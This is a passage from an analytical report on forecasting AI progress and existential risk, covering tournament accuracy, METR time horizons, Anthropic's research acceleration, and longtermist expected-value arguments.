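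Although the groups' estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold, they almost entirely agreed on where additional effort should go. The institute asked them to divide an extra 10,000 dollars, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, according to Hadshar. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead only when a survey after the tournament asked them to divide 50 billion dollars in an imagined world where nobody was yet working on any of these risks. These answers only rank the risks and do not show how much a government should spend on them in total.

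### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

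The two groups tied overall, but the superforecasters did worse on the AI questions. AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The table lists the probability each group gave to four results that occurred. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long texts. The last column gives the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

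| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

We can treat these ratios as likelihood ratios between two views of AI progress, the experts' and the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But language models improved at all of these tasks together, for largely the same reasons, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result, perhaps 3 or 4. That is a good reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but it would not outweigh a strong prior.

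Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. So we cannot correct these forecasts by assuming that all technology will arrive sooner than people predict.

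### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026) compared many of its forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best AI system would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

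Other forecasts were also too low. Most panel members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed 100 billion by July.

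The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

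Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and that AI experts did better. Leaders of AI companies came closest but were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Given this record, the agency should discount the developer's announcement, which is its first sign, but should not ignore it.

Todd was scoring a period in which progress sped up, so forecasters who had expected a slowdown would look bad. Part of the error also came from expecting scores to keep rising by the same number of points. At a steady rate of progress, a score that has doubled from 2 to 4 percent is likely to keep doubling, so it would go from 10 to 20 percent in the time that many people would expect it to go from 10 to 12. Todd reports making better forecasts after correcting for this. Forecasters were right that AI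 would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

People who already expected rapid progress forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half of the 421 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecasts were nearly exact for a test of machine-learning research, too high for a software repair test (88 percent against an actual 80.9) and too low for a hacking test (62 percent against 82).

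The survey's timing gave respondents some help. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that period, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, which made the question much easier for those who answered after the announcement.

The same people forecast test scores accurately but were less accurate about AI's effects on society. They expected three leading companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars, about half of the actual 30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology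 as the country's most important problem when about 0.6 percent did.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or less. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made them known, has also studied much longer forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored predictions that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned the spread of nuclear weapons and changes in national borders, both rare events. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage on borders, even at short range. Longer forecasts were less accurate on both subjects, and accuracy fell faster on borders.

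The study gives some support to long-range forecasting, since knowledge of a subject can still help after many years. But its longest forecasts covered 25 years, while the tournament's participants forecast 78 years ahead. Nuclear proliferation is also relatively easy to forecast, because a weapons programme takes years and most countries never start one. AI capabilities have changed so fast that forecasters have made large errors within two or three years.

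The forecasts of AI progress appear to show the same decline with distance, but distance cannot be the only cause. People looking one year ahead were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, tournament participants looking three years ahead gave low probabilities to what happened, and researchers were off by decades on open problems in mathematics. These were different people answering different questions. The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath in August 2025 were also worse than those AI Digest had collected more than half a year earlier.

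AI systems may soon replace people for much of this forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. We don't yet know how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of question. AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions cheaply, but like human forecasters, they would have no past cases of transformative AI to learn from.

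### What benchmark errors imply about 2100

To estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, forecasters have to judge whether very advanced AI will arrive, whether it will have both the means and a reason to kill nearly everyone, and whether people will fail to stop it. Benchmark results are mainly evidence about when it will arrive. A high score on a mathematics test hardly affects some other arguments that tournament participants gave for low estimates: that millions of people live in remote places, that AI would gain little by killing them, and that humans would defend themselves.

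In a follow-up survey, tournament participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The assumption raised the median superforecaster's estimate from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the median expert's from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. So even if superforecasters had been certain that AGI was coming by 2070, most of the disagreement would have remained.

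These numbers come from only 78 superforecasters and about two dozen experts, and the two surveys worded the extinction question slightly differently. AGI by 2070 is also a weaker assumption than AGI within a few years, which would leave much less time to prepare. Someone who now expects AGI very soon should probably raise the superforecasters' estimate by more than a factor of four, but the tournament data don't show how much more.

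The institute also tested whether participants who did well on the 38 resolved questions had distinctive views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, but a real connection might have been hard to detect because participants differed little in short-run accuracy and only some of the questions were about AI. In a separate comparison, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people make the same short-run forecasts, the outcomes have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between their views, so scoring those forecasts cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

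A poor record on AI progress still gives us a reason to distrust the precision of long-range estimates. If people gave a 2.3 percent chance to an event that happened within three years, we should hesitate to accept their estimate of 0.38 percent for a much less familiar event over 78 years. But the true figure is not necessarily higher, since many of the other unlikely events in the tournament did not happen, and the rule that assumed no change was hard to beat.

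More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts' view of when AGI arrives, but much closer to 1 on whether AGI leads to extinction.

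## Forecasts from trends and models of AI progress

The agency's third sign was that AI agents had begun to finish longer software projects than the past trend implied, so its analysts must already have had a trend in mind. Some forecasters make their trends explicit by extending a line on a chart or by modelling what drives AI progress. Their dates can be as wrong as a panel's, but other people can see the assumptions behind them and change them one at a time.

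### Extending a line

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long people took to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The usual way to find it is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

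chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 80 percent for a 15-minute task and 20 percent for a four-hour task. A one-hour horizon does not mean the model works for an hour, or that it could do any hour of a person's job.

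Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the best models lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

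A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a working week, so the horizon must double 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach a year in about 20 months. But the answer depends on how much of the past we fit the line to. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 210 days, a one-year horizon is more than three years away.

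Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace moves the forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

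A steady trend line may also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as easy for AI as those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast doubling could partly reflect models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

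Anyone who extends the line also assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Companies have rapidly increased the computing power and staff they devote to AI, but both may grow more slowly in future. The article *METR Time Horizons* sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true: the benchmarks could reach their ceiling without AGI, the fast pace could be temporary, or AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. The tasks also favour skills that companies work especially hard to improve. In METR's November update, models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

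Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not by itself tell us when AI will take over all coding at a leading company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used horizons to predict this, but concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does.

### The biological anchors model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford it. The model does not use benchmarks.

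Cotra's forecast starts with an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need somewhat more, because engineers might produce a less efficient design than evolution did.

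Cotra next estimated the computation needed for training, using several comparisons, or anchors. A person reaches adulthood in roughly a billion seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the brain performs about 10^24 operations while it learns. For evolution, Cotra put the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors at about 10^41 operations. Other anchors fall between these two figures and are based on neural networks of a brain-like size, using the known relationship between a network's size and the data it needs. These estimates also depend on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, which could be seconds or months. Another anchor takes its number of adjustable settings from the size of the human genome. Cotra gave most weight to the neural network anchors, 5 percent to the anchor based on a human lifetime, and 10 percent to the possibility that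 all the anchors were too low.

Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion by 2025 and keep rising. For each year, she compared the affordable computation with the range of possible requirements. The resulting probability of transformative AI rises over the century and passes 50 percent around 2050.

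Cotra was right that computing power would drive much of the progress, and her guess about spending was of the right order, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 180 over five years, compared with about 4 at Cotra's rate. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the 50 percent date to about 2040.

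Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that an AI system need not use computation in anything like the way a brain does, so the brain's computation may be very weak evidence about when AI will arrive. The size of the error on algorithms partly supports him, because a fixed biological requirement matters less if algorithms can cut it by a factor of 180 in five years. But Cotra's range for the requirement ran from 10^24 to 10^41 operations, and her model showed that someone this uncertain could still expect transformative AI within decades.

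### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions.

In December 2025 it released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was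 possible, but reported that month that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

The forecast dates soon began to move earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August update made little further difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before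 2028.

METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic influenced them most. They calculated that it implies AI is making progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
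| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

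These methods agree fairly well, but they largely use evidence from one company, so they are far from five independent forecasts. The earliest date comes from a model in which fewer than 4 percent of runs matched reality. The model may therefore have the wrong structure, in which case the runs that did match could be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked into why so few runs matched and reached no strong conclusion. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

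It makes sense for forecasters to change their minds when their model fails, but a planner who followed every revision would have relaxed in December and rushed in November. The group's dates moved by years within twelve months, and the planner should expect that they could do so again.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The agency's first sign was a developer's announcement that AI systems were doing a growing share of its research. This sign matters more than most because automating research could change the trend that forecasters are extending. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could accelerate far beyond that trend.

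METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

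The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

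Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for the 80 percent figure. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state that it depended on redacted evidence, so Anthropic could not simply turn a negative finding into a positive one. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about material they might have read differently.

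There are some reasons to trust METR's conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have been looking for it. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

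METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the report Anthropic released in August. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

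Suppose more training compute and better algorithms each contribute 1 unit of AI progress a year. If total progress doubles from 2 units a year to 4 and training compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, which is triple their earlier contribution. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling or tripling progress would then require labour to become four or nine times as effective. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour would now need to be perhaps ten times as effective. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

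The match with the staff reports is less impressive than it looks, because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower, though the tools have improved enormously since then.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but research compute is a separate input. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, which reduces METR's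 80 percent to 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half. If that is right, the acceleration can continue only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips, which is much harder than running more copies of a model.

### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the one-time benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments that is still being updated, points out that the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but they aren't.

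This explanation fits both the lower figure of 1.4 that METR gets when it includes other companies and METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. METR thinks the fast pace has continued mainly because of AI, but it cannot publish its reasons, so outsiders can't rule out nostalgebraist's account.

Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line, and no other change. The unreleased internal models that METR added to the chart are evidence against a single jump followed by the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a milder acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, fits the data quite well. These curves differ little over the past year but would diverge widely over a few more years.

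In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately revised the forecast that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI must provide much more research labour, that labour must be useful without a matching increase in computing power, and the extra research must produce enough further improvement. The past year is good evidence for the first condition. It is also evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up research at all, though such a shortage could still slow progress later. Someone who doubts that AI caused the past year's speed-up should instead conclude that ordinary research effort produces more progress than expected.

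### OpenAI's loss data and Google DeepMind's report

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on 22 November, when its chief scientist described how well its models predict text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using predictive accuracy as a common measure of progress. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Lower loss means better prediction, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

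OpenAI gave pretraining loss figures for 13 models, all measured on its own unpublished code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of code is now rising by about 17 percent a year, up from 2 percent.

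Again, there is an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied its accumulated ideas using computing power that was already available. The loss would then fall quickly until the backlog ran out, and more slowly after that.

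The measure also has limits. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that it had little unpublished code to test on. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score similarly, although the later model was far more capable. Pretraining loss misses most of that gain, which came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also releases Anthropic's own loss curve.

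The sevenfold change is also missing from the ECI and from METR's similar index. METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain the gap, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they offer this only as a hypothesis. Until someone explains the gap, the loss data are better evidence of a change in OpenAI's pretraining than of a change in how fast AI capabilities improve.

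In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

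Both statements could be true if the change came in the weeks between them, or if AI has become a major source of progress that would otherwise have slowed. The October report included measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But it covers only one company, and AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic before it does so elsewhere.

### How likely the evidence would be without a lasting acceleration

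Suppose "lasting acceleration" means that AI is making progress at the leading companies substantially faster, and will keep doing so for at least two years. The figures below are guesses at how likely each observation would be if this were true and if it were false:

| Observation | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that Anthropic's progress has doubled | 60% | 20% | 3 |
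| OpenAI's loss falls seven times as fast | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind measures no significant speed-up | 35% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Its chief later calls AI's help a major factor | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

The first ratio is only 3 because late reasoning training, extra research compute or a single jump could also have produced much of what METR saw. Someone who had read the redacted evidence might use a much higher or lower figure. If the observations are independent, the combined ratio is 3.6, which should raise a credence of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, to about 47 percent. If OpenAI's backlog explains the loss data so well that their ratio should be only 1.2, the result falls to about 35 percent.

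Given these guesses, a lasting acceleration is a serious possibility, but anyone who treats it as established is relying on a higher prior or better information. A developer's announcement that AI is doing its research, METR's assessment of that developer, and a forecast based mainly on that assessment together give the agency little more than one piece of evidence.

### Which signals are dependable

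In their April 2026 study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues trust three signals of AI progress most: trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware; capital investment, because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong; and scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's loss and the resources used to train it. Benchmarks are less dependable because scores on leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years and their questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but outsiders can judge it only from indirect evidence unless companies share their data.

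The most dependable signals are therefore not the most informative. We can count chips and dollars fairly accurately, but both would probably keep rising for some time even if transformative AI were decades away. Evidence that AI had automated most AI research would have a much higher likelihood ratio, but this is the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Sarma and colleagues also find it reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent, but that seems overstated because the people who answer surveys, trade in the markets and choose the models' inputs are all reacting to the same new AI systems.

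### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect the events they describe, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the limits of current methods. Moore's law began in 1965 as an observation about the number of components on a chip. Chipmakers later used it to plan their work, which helped keep it true. A forecast of rapid AI progress can likewise attract investment that speeds up progress.

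A forecast can also help to prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development, and they call for a pause in the same article. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data so that companies could use the data to agree on limits. If companies adopted such limits, the trend would no longer show how fast they could progress. Kaplan warns that the limits would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which would make it harder to infer from loss what their models can do.

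Suppose an AI disaster has a 40 percent chance of happening if a government does nothing and a 10 percent chance if it prepares, and the government prepares only when the published forecast is above 20 percent. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 20 percent lowers the chance to 10 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 40 percent.

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that state what would happen under different choices. Here, the forecaster can publish the chance of disaster if the government prepares and the chance if it doesn't. Both numbers remain correct whatever the government does, and the government can compare them to see how much its preparations would achieve. But we will see the outcome of only one choice. If the government prepares and no disaster follows, we won't know from that alone whether the warning was a false alarm or the preparations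 worked.

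## How the size of the future enters the calculation

So far the agency has counted only the dollars its country would lose within five years. People who defend the asymmetry argument by appealing to vast futures would also count everyone who might live after us, so they need to estimate how many people that could be.

### Counting future people

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent the rest of human history. He believed most people hold the opposite view.

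In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated how many lives the future might contain. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could support 10^16 lives of ordinary length. If people settle other star systems, the future could contain at least 10^34 years of human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, it could contain at least 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives.

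Bostrom then multiplied these figures by small changes in risk. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8, so even on the smallest estimate, reducing existential risk by that much is worth 10^8 lives, or a hundred times the value of a million lives. He gave his estimate for minds on computers only a 1 percent chance of being correct and considered a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He valued that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but his figures multiply to 10^30. An error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of this kind of multiplication.

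Bostrom assumes that a typical life has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who rejects the last assumption can reject the argument without disputing any of the numbers.

### One chance in 100,000 for a billion dollars

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects more than about a century away matter most. They compare long-term projects with a very good short-term one, distributing mosquito nets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

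Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10^24. Such estimates are large because the biggest possible futures dominate the average. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 people by itself. For readers who distrust such scenarios, Greaves and MacAskill also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14. The restricted estimate assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, all on Earth and none digital.

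They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much AI safety work achieves. Experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 percent, so they regard 0.1 percent over the coming century as highly conservative. They then estimate that 1 billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of these catastrophes. Multiplying 0.1 percent by 1 percent gives 0.001 percent, so the billion would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The table lists the expected lives saved per 100 dollars for this and two other projects:

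| Project | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risk from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the AI project beats mosquito nets in every column, but its estimate also has the least evidence behind it. The 0.1 percent seems defensible, since even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The 1 percent is a guess, but on the restricted estimate AI spending would still match mosquito nets if it prevented only 0.00025 percent of catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill also say that their argument depends on these problems being neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus spent less than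 30 million dollars a year on it. If other funders have since paid for the best projects, another billion would achieve less.

If spending the agency's $1 billion also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10^14 lives, it would save a billion lives in expectation, or one per dollar. A rise in the agency's credence from 9.5 to 30 percent would hardly matter by comparison.

### Why high risk makes the future smaller

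A million-year future requires people to survive thousands of centuries after this one. David Thorstad, a philosopher, examines the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. We survive this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when we survive it, the expected value of the future is:

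v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

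(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

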